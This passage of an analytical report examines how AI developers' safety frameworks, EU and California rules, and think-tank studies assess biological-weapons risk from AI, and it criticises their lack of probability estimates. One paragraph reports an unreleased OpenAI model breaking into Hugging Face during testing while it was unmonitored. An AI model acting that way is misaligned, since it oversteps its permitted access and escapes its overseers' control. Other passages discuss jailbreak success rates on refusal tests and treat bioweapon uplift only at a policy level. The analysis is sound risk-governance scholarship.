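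By comparing against 2021, OpenAI also leaves other companies' models out of the baseline. Suppose four companies release equally helpful models. All four reach the High threshold, even though withdrawing any one would hardly reduce the help available to an attacker. Without a fixed date, each new model could look harmless next to the one before it. But with one, the High label reflects how much AI in general helps novices, and a reader can't infer from it how much danger OpenAI itself has added.

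### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, its staff write a report on the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the full board can reverse.

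Much of the evidence could be numerical. OpenAI's examples include how often testers with a given level of resources defeat a safeguard, what share of harmful requests the monitors catch, and how long staff take to fix a known weakness. OpenAI also commits to setting an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't state the thresholds. These figures would help an analyst estimate *f*, the chance that safeguards fail.

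OpenAI announced the 2025 revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch agrees that the new version is clearly better, but objects that OpenAI generally gives no level of assurance in the sections on safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

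In the earlier invented example, the baseline risk was 2,000 expected deaths a year and the model made success five times more likely. The model adds 800 expected deaths a year if safeguards fail 10% of the time, and 80 if they fail 1% of the time. Because the framework sets no level, OpenAI could call the risk sufficiently minimized in either case without contradicting it.

If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that relaxing them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The last condition requires comparing total risk with and without the change. An attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from OpenAI's model, so the increase might be tiny. But if the rival's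 model is slightly weaker or harder to obtain, the increase depends on how many attackers would switch to OpenAI's, and the word "meaningfully" doesn't set a limit on that number.

### The statement that OpenAI estimates probability

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and presents the new document as applying parts of the earlier one to specific regulations. The company writes that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI.

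The published part of this estimate is a set of three tiers. In Tier 1, a model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. In Tier 2, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In Tier 3, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without a human. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the 2025 High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

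A tier of this kind describes capability. It would stay the same if the number of would-be attackers doubled or every safeguard failed, although either change would affect the probability of harm. OpenAI writes that the tiers quantify capabilities against "uplift metrics", but the descriptions contain no metric, such as a success rate, a ratio of scores, or the number of people who gain a new ability.

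There are two ways to reconcile the statement with the tiers. OpenAI may have separate probability estimates that it doesn't publish. It writes that it considers "the scale and probability of harm" when it judges residual risk, and that the public document is a summary of a fuller framework for European purposes. Or it may regard the choice of a tier as the estimate. The second interpretation fits the text better, because OpenAI writes in the same passage that it estimates these risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". If that is what it means, its use of "probability" overstates what the tiers can express.

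OpenAI also commits not to release a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It has not published a number for those levels, whereas the aviation rule requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The company does write down why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. If it published those conditions, outsiders could watch for them even without a probability.

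### When OpenAI cannot rule out a capability

OpenAI reports that, "out of an abundance of caution", it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is partly a response to the limits of testing. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes does not necessarily have it. Users may also get better performance from a model than its testers did, so OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

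Under this rule, a High label can reflect very different evidence. Suppose the company rules out a capability only when it is at least 95% sure that the model lacks it. A model with a 6% chance of having the capability and one with a 95% chance would both be labeled High. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example about virologists, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1% if the model has the capability and 0.2% if it doesn't. The overall yearly chance would be about 0.25% for the first model and about 0.96%, nearly four times as high, for the second.

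The rule is sensible if missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. But a High label isn't necessarily a finding that the model would help a novice make a weapon.

OpenAI used the same reasoning about cyberattacks in the summer of 2026. It first announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a model called Astra. After more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model did meet the Critical threshold, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI had clearly become more confident between the two announcements, but it stated both conclusions without giving a probability.

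Between those announcements, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to the finding about Astra and to an incident during testing in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Treating unresolved doubts as positive results does not protect against capabilities that nobody suspected.

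Constantin also reports that the new monitoring OpenAI introduced in response adds roughly 20% to the computing a training run needs. To judge whether the extra computing is worthwhile, a reader would have to know how much harm the monitoring is likely to prevent.

### What the European Code accepts as an estimate

OpenAI's phrase about severity and probability closely follows the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can sign this voluntary code and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter name OpenAI's o3 as one of the advanced models whose providers have these obligations.

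Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists five parts to the analysis of each serious risk. Developers gather background information, test the model, describe how harm could occur, estimate the risk, and monitor the model after release. The risk estimate must state "the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

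Developers may give their risk estimates in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative form. For the same biological risk, one developer might write "0.1% to 1% a year", a second might score its likelihood at 2 on a scale of 5, and a third might write "unlikely". Only the first estimate lets a reader calculate expected deaths or compare the risk with another company's. AI Frontiers calls risk estimation a major advance on current practice and at one point describes it as quantifying probability and severity. The word "quantifying" is too strong if a developer can comply by writing "unlikely".

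Regulators might still have grounds to ask for more. In *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code that covers these risks, signatories recognise that they will often need to use "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule a risk out. Righetti and others have published numerical models of biological risk, so a regulator could argue that a bare "unlikely" no longer meets that standard. A developer could reply that such models rest on guesses about attackers and that a percentage would make those guesses look like measurements. Since the Code allows all three formats, the regulator would have to show that the developer's analysis was poor, not merely that it was in words.

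Signatories must also set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to release a model. A developer that writes "unlikely" in its estimate therefore has to explain, at least to the regulator, why that probability is low enough.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the state's transparency act, defines severity precisely but leaves likelihood vague. It addresses the "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. For weapons, the model's contribution must be "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one.

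Legislators did not specify in the definition how probable a risk must be to count as material. A one-in-ten chance of such an attack would surely qualify, but developers might disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance does.

OpenAI's governance framework restates California's definition with a slightly different severity threshold. It refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries, so an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may have no practical effect, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including" and so doesn't limit itself to such cases.

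The gap between California's severity threshold and the Preparedness Framework's matters more. Someone could consistently put the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people at 1% and the chance of one that kills thousands at 0.1%. If one developer published the first figure and another published the second, both without the threshold, the first developer's estimate of the risk would seem ten times higher even if the two held the same view.

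The law also excludes information that people can get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model behind products such as ChatGPT. As with OpenAI's 2021 baseline, a developer therefore can't dismiss its model's help because a competitor's model offers it too.

California law requires large developers to explain, in a published framework, how they decide whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer can satisfy that wording with a capability threshold and a possibility claim. When developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, but the law doesn't require those results to include a probability.

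### What reaches the public

Developers who sign the European Code send a full report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the Code, before putting the model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute, they publish summarised versions "as necessary". A developer could therefore give the AI Office a percentage and describe the risk to the public only in words.

In California the division depends on whether developers release a model or use it internally. Developers publish the summaries for models they release, but may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally,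 normally every three months. The Legislature exempted these summaries from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according to an analysis of the amendments for the Legislature.

Private numerical estimates may therefore exist in the full reports to the AI Office, in the passages that developers remove, or in the summaries sent to California. But a confidential report can be as qualitative as a public one, so these channels are weak evidence that anyone has calculated a probability.

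The law limits how far a developer's public statements can depart from its private estimates. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that privately put the yearly chance of an attack at 10% and publicly called it negligible would be hard to defend. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

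OpenAI's system cards can serve as the public summary, because California lets developers include the required information in a larger document. In the governance framework, OpenAI writes that it publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports when it launches a model. In the Preparedness Framework, it promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked category, its reasons for releasing the model and, above the High threshold, its safeguards. It reserves the right to summarise or redact these disclosures. OpenAI could keep all these promises in a system card that gives neither the probability of an attack nor the expected number of deaths.

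Outside its system cards, OpenAI also writes in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* that AI capabilities useful for studying disease have "implications" for biological security, and that societies will need these capabilities to strengthen their preparedness faster than the capabilities increase risk. This is a sensible aim, but nobody can tell whether a society is achieving it without some measure of both rates.

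### Safety cases and layers of defence

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a more demanding kind of document, the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, about the risk a system poses. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

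A safety case can include probabilities but doesn't have to. An engineer might argue that a part will fail less than once in a billion hours, or that the design makes a certain failure physically impossible. OpenAI's early guidelines on training models cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A safety case about biological weapons would also have to account for human attackers, including how many there are and how long they persist.

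In November 2026, OpenAI followed with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which is organised by stages in a model's life. During research, OpenAI isolates models in restricted computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour and monitors it closely. When the public gains access, OpenAI adds protection against misuse. This last stage matters most for a would-be attacker with an ordinary account. OpenAI calls the approach "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that one can stop what another misses.

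The probability that all the layers fail depends on how often they fail together, as well as on how many there are. Suppose an attacker faces three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. All three fail together one time in a thousand if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if any trick that beats one also beats the others. To support a figure near one in a thousand, OpenAI would have to test how often the later safeguards stop attackers who have already beaten the first.

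## Frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

A developer could decide when to hold back a model by setting a limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills thousands. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded, calls this a risk threshold in its guide *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The Forum writes that such a threshold measures risk directly but is "difficult to implement reliably" because future risks are complex and uncertain. It finds that developers are converging instead on capability thresholds, which are based on how much a model helps non-experts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, likewise finds that most rely on capability thresholds.

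The Forum's objection has some force. A developer eager to release a model could lower a guessed probability from 1% to 0.1%, and nobody could show that the new guess was wrong. A test score is harder to adjust. But a developer choosing a capability threshold must still judge that the risk from models below it is low enough to release them, and readers never see that judgement.

### Google DeepMind and "additional expected harm"

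Google DeepMind comes closest, at least in its wording, to a threshold based on expected deaths. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, has a single critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI.

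Google DeepMind's threshold of added expected harm at severe scale can be read in two ways, and the company doesn't say how many deaths count as severe or how much added harm is enough. Suppose "severe" means at least 1,000 deaths, and a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. The model then adds 100 expected deaths a year. If the added expected harm must itself be severe, the model is well below the threshold. If any added expected harm from severe attacks counts, the model has crossed it, and so would a model that added a thousandth as much expected harm.

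The April version also introduced a lower "tracked" level, for models that create a "material risk" of attacks with "significant but not severe" harm. It gives no figure for "material" or "significant". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, five months before the tracked level was introduced, so it could not rate the model against that level.

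Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations, with an alert threshold set slightly below the critical level. When a model reaches that threshold, staff and sometimes outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level. If they find it still distant and the risk acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold. Google DeepMind automatically treats a model that reaches neither the tracked nor the critical level as an acceptable risk, reasoning that such a model shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to serious harm.

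If a model reaches one of the levels, the company adds safeguards and assesses the residual risk. It releases the model once the "increase in likelihood of harm" from doing so is at "an acceptable level". This is the step where someone has to judge a probability, and the framework contains neither the probability nor the acceptable level.

The assessment may cover how likely people are to attempt misuse, how likely they are to get around the safeguards, and how bad the consequences would be. These are close to *N*, *f* and *D* in the formula for expected deaths. Google DeepMind writes that "expert-driven estimates of other parameters" will help it to assess residual risk. Since it already lists the right quantities and plans to estimate some of them, it could publish a range for each. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but objects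 that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

The baseline also changes between the two steps. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model is dangerous, but may compare it with rivals' models to decide whether to release it. The company reasons that if an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already public, one more release probably adds little risk. In that case, it can release a model even at the critical level.

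### Meta's refusal targets

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts from outcomes that the company wants to prevent. There are three for biology and chemistry:

- people with low or moderate skills obtain known weapons of medium impact
- highly skilled people obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones
- highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities

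Meta describes a catastrophic outcome as "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" and gives no number of deaths. Its other criteria for choosing outcomes closely resemble OpenAI's, and they also set no minimum probability.

A model is "high" risk if its release "could substantially contribute" to any scenario that leads to one of these outcomes. It is "critical" if continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release could "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta also classes as "critical" new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot "adequately characterize or bound". This provision is unusual, and it is sensible because it treats not knowing a probability as a reason for more caution. It also suggests that Meta thinks it can bound the likelihood of more familiar risks, but Meta publishes no such bounds.

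The framework does contain numbers for safeguards. As an "illustrative example", Meta says it requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could support the development of biological weapons. The minimum is 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the safeguards. Meta may raise these figures for more capable models or riskier kinds of release.

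An invented model shows how the process works:

1. Meta tests the model without safeguards and tries to bring out its full abilities. The model matches specialists at finding errors in laboratory procedures.
2. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide that it could substantially contribute to a small group's attempt to make a known weapon. They rate it high.
3. Meta adds safeguards. The model now refuses or answers safely 86% of the time on BioTIER, and 45% of the time under the most effective attack that the testers try. It passes both tests.
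4. Staff assess whether the safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", which means that the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario.
5. One of the two executives approves the release, asks for more evidence or requires stronger safeguards.

Steps 2 and 4 depend on unstated likelihoods. In step 2, the executives have to judge how much a specialist's score on a test would raise a novice's chance of making a weapon. In step 4, the staff know that someone who uses the best attack gets an unsafe answer 55% of the time and can ask again. They can still conclude that the risk is moderate if they judge it likely that few people will find that attack, that Meta will catch those who do, or that the answers aren't enough to make a weapon.

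The passing scores also barely constrain *f*. Safeguards that fail for 1% of determined attackers could get the same scores of 86% and 45% on a set of questions as safeguards that fail for 90%.

Meta publishes a numerical limit for hacking but not for biological capabilities. In hacking, a model counts as moderate or lower if it scores below 75% in every category of simple challenges, with ten attempts at each. For biological capabilities, Meta says only that it compares results with thresholds such as the performance of specialists "where possible". Meta announced the framework together with a Safety & Preparedness Report on its Muse Spark model. The report is the first of a series in which Meta promises to give its test results and its reasons for each release.

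### The limit that xAI dropped

xAI, the developer of Grok, has gone from a placeholder to a firm number and then to no number at all. In a draft from February, xAI (2025) proposed a limit of "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. By 30 December, xAI (2025) had a working rule: it would release a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, was an assessment under that framework. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June doesn't include the limit.

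The 1 in 20 was the clearest commitment of its kind among these developers. It was the share of restricted questions that the model answered, though it is easy to misread as a 5% risk. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who asked for one missing fact in 20 different ways would have a 64% chance of getting it (1 − 0.95²⁰). Someone who needed ten separate facts and had one attempt at each would have about one chance in ten trillion of getting them all. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, but the example shows that the rate alone is a poor guide to an attacker's prospects.

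The December framework also took its severity threshold from California law, and the June version leaves this out too. Instead, xAI follows the five steps of the European Code of Practice and says it estimates "the probability and severity of harm" with state-of-the-art methods. It then reviews "risk tiers" and adds a safety margin before deciding whether the risk is acceptable. xAI publishes no estimates, tier definitions or margin size. The December version stated a limit, so a reader could ask whether a model met it.

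xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has sections on seven tests of biological and chemical ability and another on refusals, but none on the probability or severity of an attack. Its stated main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. (The company, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, has since released Grok 4.7, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.)

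An outside test gives some idea of how Grok's safeguards perform. The company LatchBio gave AI models 46 hazardous tasks disguised as ordinary research, along with routine biological work. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model exceeded 50% on both. Grok failed to refuse about 41% of the hazardous tasks, eight times the old limit. This comparison is harsh because LatchBio hid the hazards on purpose, and a model that doesn't refuse a task may still fail at it. With so few tasks, the refusal rate could also be off by up to 14 percentage points either way.

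xAI adds that it considers the risk of refusing useful biological work "as equally serious" as the risk of helping malicious users. Too many refusals could slow down the detection of an outbreak, so the claim isn't absurd. But it compares two expected harms without estimating either.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's coloured zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, released version 1.0 of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. In an accompanying risk analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, researchers applied the framework to recent models from many developers in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. They describe each threat by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capabilities that would enable it, then test models for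 those capabilities.

Two lines divide the results into three zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk that the framework treats as intolerable. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The developer should suspend development or release of models in the red zone.

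The colours indicate what a developer should do, much as OpenAI's High and Critical labels do, and have no probabilities attached. Whoever sets the thresholds judges likelihood when deciding where on a scale of capability the early warning should start and where the risk becomes intolerable.

The researchers found no model in the red zone in any area. For biological and chemical risks, they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and they added that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling. Their claim is only that most models might belong in a risk category, which is two steps away from the chance of an attack. This wording is more candid than a plain yellow rating because it makes clear that the tests did not settle the question.

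| Developer and version | Biological threshold | Severity bar | Numerical limit | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Help that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "Severe", with no figure | None | None published; release depends on an "acceptable" increase in likelihood |
| Meta, version 2, 2026 | "Could substantially contribute" to a weapons scenario | "Catastrophic", with no figure | Safe responses on BioTIER: 80%, or 40% under attack | None published |
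| xAI, June 2026 | Risk tiers, not published | None; over 50 deaths or serious injuries in the previous version | None; under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered in the previous version | xAI says it estimates one but doesn't publish it |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, version 1.0, July 2025 | Yellow and red lines | "Intolerable" at the red line | Capability limits on tests | None attached to the zones |

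## Think-tank, academy and intergovernmental reports

The best-known reports from think tanks, academies and government-backed expert panels give no probability in their headline claims. These organizations don't sell AI models, so they could publish an alarming probability without having to justify releasing a product. Some researchers instead assert that AI has or hasn't raised the risk, and others describe what AI can do and leave the likelihood open.

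### Tacit knowledge and the claim of increased risk

RAND, a US research organisation, published the firmest of these claims in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). The title states the paper's conclusion without the qualifier "could".

"Increase" might mean that models have made an attack more likely than before they existed, or that the risk is higher than earlier assessments suggested. The title makes the first claim, but much of the argument concerns the second. In a June 2025 preprint, Brent and McKelvey set out to show that existing safety assessments underestimate the risk. RAND's summary of the final version uses the word "probability" once, in saying that those assessments "may create a false sense of security", leading to "an increased probability" that someone uses such weapons. The summary presents this increase as a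 possibility and doesn't give its size.

Brent and McKelvey argue that the assessments are wrong partly because they rely on the assumption that a weapon requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire at the laboratory bench and find hard to put into words. Under this assumption, a novice with perfect written instructions will still fail. Brent and McKelvey break the skill down into parts, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a language model can explain each part.

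Brent and McKelvey's main historical case comes from chemistry. Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the 2011 attacks, made explosives and built a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, a 2026 blog post about the RAND paper, he had no real scientific training, learned from the internet and repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that this work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also questioned three 2024 models and found that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

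Breivik's success shows that an untrained person can do difficult technical work, but not how often such people succeed. To estimate that rate, an analyst would need to know how many others tried something similar and gave up, hurt themselves or got caught. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recounts a contrasting case from the 1990s, in which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempts at biological weapons despite having millions of dollars and a team of technical staff.

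Breivik also worked without an AI model, so in the formula for expected deaths his case bears on *p*, the chance of success without AI. It suggests that *p* is higher than sceptics think. A higher *p* makes a given uplift more dangerous but leaves less room for uplift.

The dialogues concern AI, but they are evidence about the quality of instructions. Brent and McKelvey disagree with their critics about whether good instructions are enough.

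Even so, the argument should change some readers' probabilities. Suppose someone is 90% sure that tacit knowledge stops every novice, and thinks that if it doesn't, a novice with a model has a 1% chance of success. Their overall estimate is 0.1%. If the paper reduces the 90% to 60%, the estimate rises to 0.4%. But the reader had to supply every number, and someone who never believed in the barrier would have no reason to change their estimate. Brent and McKelvey offer a verbal comparison with an unstated baseline, like OpenAI's "significantly increased likelihood".

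They recommend tests that cover more of the work involved in making a weapon, and add that broader measures may still be necessary.

### What a null result on planning shows

Nearly two years earlier, RAND had published almost the opposite conclusion in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In the study, 12 teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023.

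Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so a plan needed high scores on both to do well overall. One team with a model scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall.

Teams without a model averaged 3.52, and teams with one averaged 3.30. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The p-value does not measure the probability that AI is harmless or the probability of an attack.

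With so few teams, the exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have lowered the average score by as much as 1.2 points or raised it by as much as 0.8. No team reached 7, the score at which a plan counts as satisfactory, and a rise of 0.8 would have taken the average only to 4.3.

A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last, although both had a model. Another extra team, skilled at getting around models' safeguards, came first. Mouton and colleagues attribute much of its success to careful reading of the scientific literature. Its plan also did not go through the formal review, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

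Mouton and colleagues suggest several explanations for the null result. The researchers may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, the design may have prevented anyone from writing a workable plan, or the task may be very hard. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so its results partly reflect its safeguards.

Even a much larger exercise would not have produced a probability of attack. At best, it would have shown that *U*, the uplift, was close to 1 for planning with those two models. Expected deaths would then be close to the baseline, which the exercise did not measure and which could be large or small. The exercise also did not test whether the models would help with the laboratory work that follows a plan. In their abstract, however, Mouton and colleagues go from plans to risk and conclude that the models "did not measurably change the operational risk" of an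 attack. The title of Brent and McKelvey's paper makes the same kind of claim in the opposite direction. Both claims could be right, because Brent and McKelvey used newer models and asked about laboratory work instead of planning. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in either study.

Mouton and colleagues also cite a historical frequency, which is closer to a probability than anything their exercise measured. The Global Terrorism Database records 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. That is about 0.017%, though they print it as 0.0001%. The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or nine in total. At that rate, such attacks would kill about one person every five or six years. But this record is a poor guide to catastrophes, because by the 3/*n* rule, 50 years without a mass-casualty attack of this kind is compatible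 with a true rate as high as 6% a year. If each such attack killed a million people, the expected toll at that rate would be 60,000 deaths a year.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly concluded that the models of its time did not "meaningfully increase" the risk compared with the internet alone. It also called for research on the link between access to information and the likelihood of real harm, which the RAND exercise had not measured.

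### Capability and timing without likelihood

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, avoided estimating the threat in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The report's committee studied specialised AI tools trained on biological data and excluded general chatbots. It used no classified information and wrote that its work was "not intended to be a threat assessment".

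The committee asked how much these tools add to what a designer can already do. It concluded that the tools could redesign toxins, although the harm would probably be local, and might predict some features related to disease severity. No available tool could design a new virus from scratch. Someone would still have to physically make any design, which the committee considered a significant bottleneck.

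The National Academies committee wrote that deliberate and accidental releases have been rare but "remain theoretically possible and could have catastrophic consequences". The committee presents both a release and its severity as possibilities.

The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy. If researchers collect a certain kind of data, the government should watch for a certain capability and, if it appears, assess the risk. These rules resemble conditional probabilities without numbers, but they are still useful because outsiders can tell when a condition is met. One condition is an AI model that can "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers had used AI to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. One success may not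 count as "predictably", but it brings the government much closer to the point where the committee wanted it to assess the risk.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes a bolder claim about timing, writing that popular language models "could soon drastically lower the informational barriers" to biological attacks. "Drastically" and "soon" describe how large the change might be and when it might come, but "could" does not indicate how likely it is.

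CSIS relies on other people's tests and judgements for evidence. It quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. It also reports that one Anthropic employee scored 91% on a planning trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, above the 80% threshold, but acknowledges that the average score was below the threshold. One person's score is weak evidence of uplift, because in a large enough group somebody will do well with or without a model.

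CSIS also compares the American biological weapons programme of the Second World War, which employed about 4,500 people, with the work of two Canadian scientists who recreated the extinct horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000. The comparison suggests that more people could now make a dangerous virus. But *N* in the formula is the number of people who try, and the work of trained scientists with a medical purpose is little evidence of that number.

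Based on this evidence, CSIS recommends more money for government testing bodies, tests of biological design tools, and better screening of DNA orders. It calls this a "high-return, low-cost" policy, but doesn't estimate the return in its summary of the case.

### The same evidence in several reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote to inform governments, is more cautious and describes "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI increases biological and chemical risk. The January 2025 edition stated that rapid progress on tests made large-scale risks "increasingly hard to rule out". This phrase describes the state of the evidence, since risks can become harder to rule out simply because models outgrow the available tests, even if the chance of an attack stays the same.

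The experts say the main gap in the evidence is "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates". Researchers who study real weapons work may break laws or treaties, and their results could help attackers. Much of the relevant data is classified. Researchers therefore test harmless substitutes, and the experts say it is unclear whether these tests make the risk look too high or too low.

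By then, both Righetti's model and the 2025 expert panel's forecasts had supplied estimates, but the experts' section on biological risks contains no figure from either. It does contain percentages that a hurried reader could mistake for the chance of an attack. For example, one study found that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of the best-performing tools were both.

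Readers of several of these reports may also count the same evidence more than once. The International AI Safety Report and CSIS both cite the 94% result, and both cite the precautions that OpenAI and Anthropic took when they could not exclude a dangerous capability. Readers may mistake a precaution for a finding once several reports have repeated it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) acknowledges that evidence on catastrophic AI risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments. It also cites an expert consensus that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. If those experts relied on the same tests, their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

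| Report | Main claim about risk | Kind of claim | Main numbers | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Models did not measurably change it | Verbal comparison, from a capability measurement | Scores for attack plans | Monitor newer models and run larger tests |
| Brent and McKelvey, 2025 | Models increase it | Verbal comparison with an unstated baseline | None for likelihood | Better tests, and perhaps broader measures |
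| National Academies, 2025 | Deliberate releases are "theoretically possible" | Possibility claim | None for likelihood | "If-then" monitoring of data and capabilities |
| CSIS, 2025 | Models "could soon drastically lower" barriers | Possibility claim | Developers' and researchers' test scores | Government testing and better DNA screening |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "Substantial uncertainty" about the increase | No likelihood stated | Test scores and shares of tools | None, by design |

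### Public warnings in 2026

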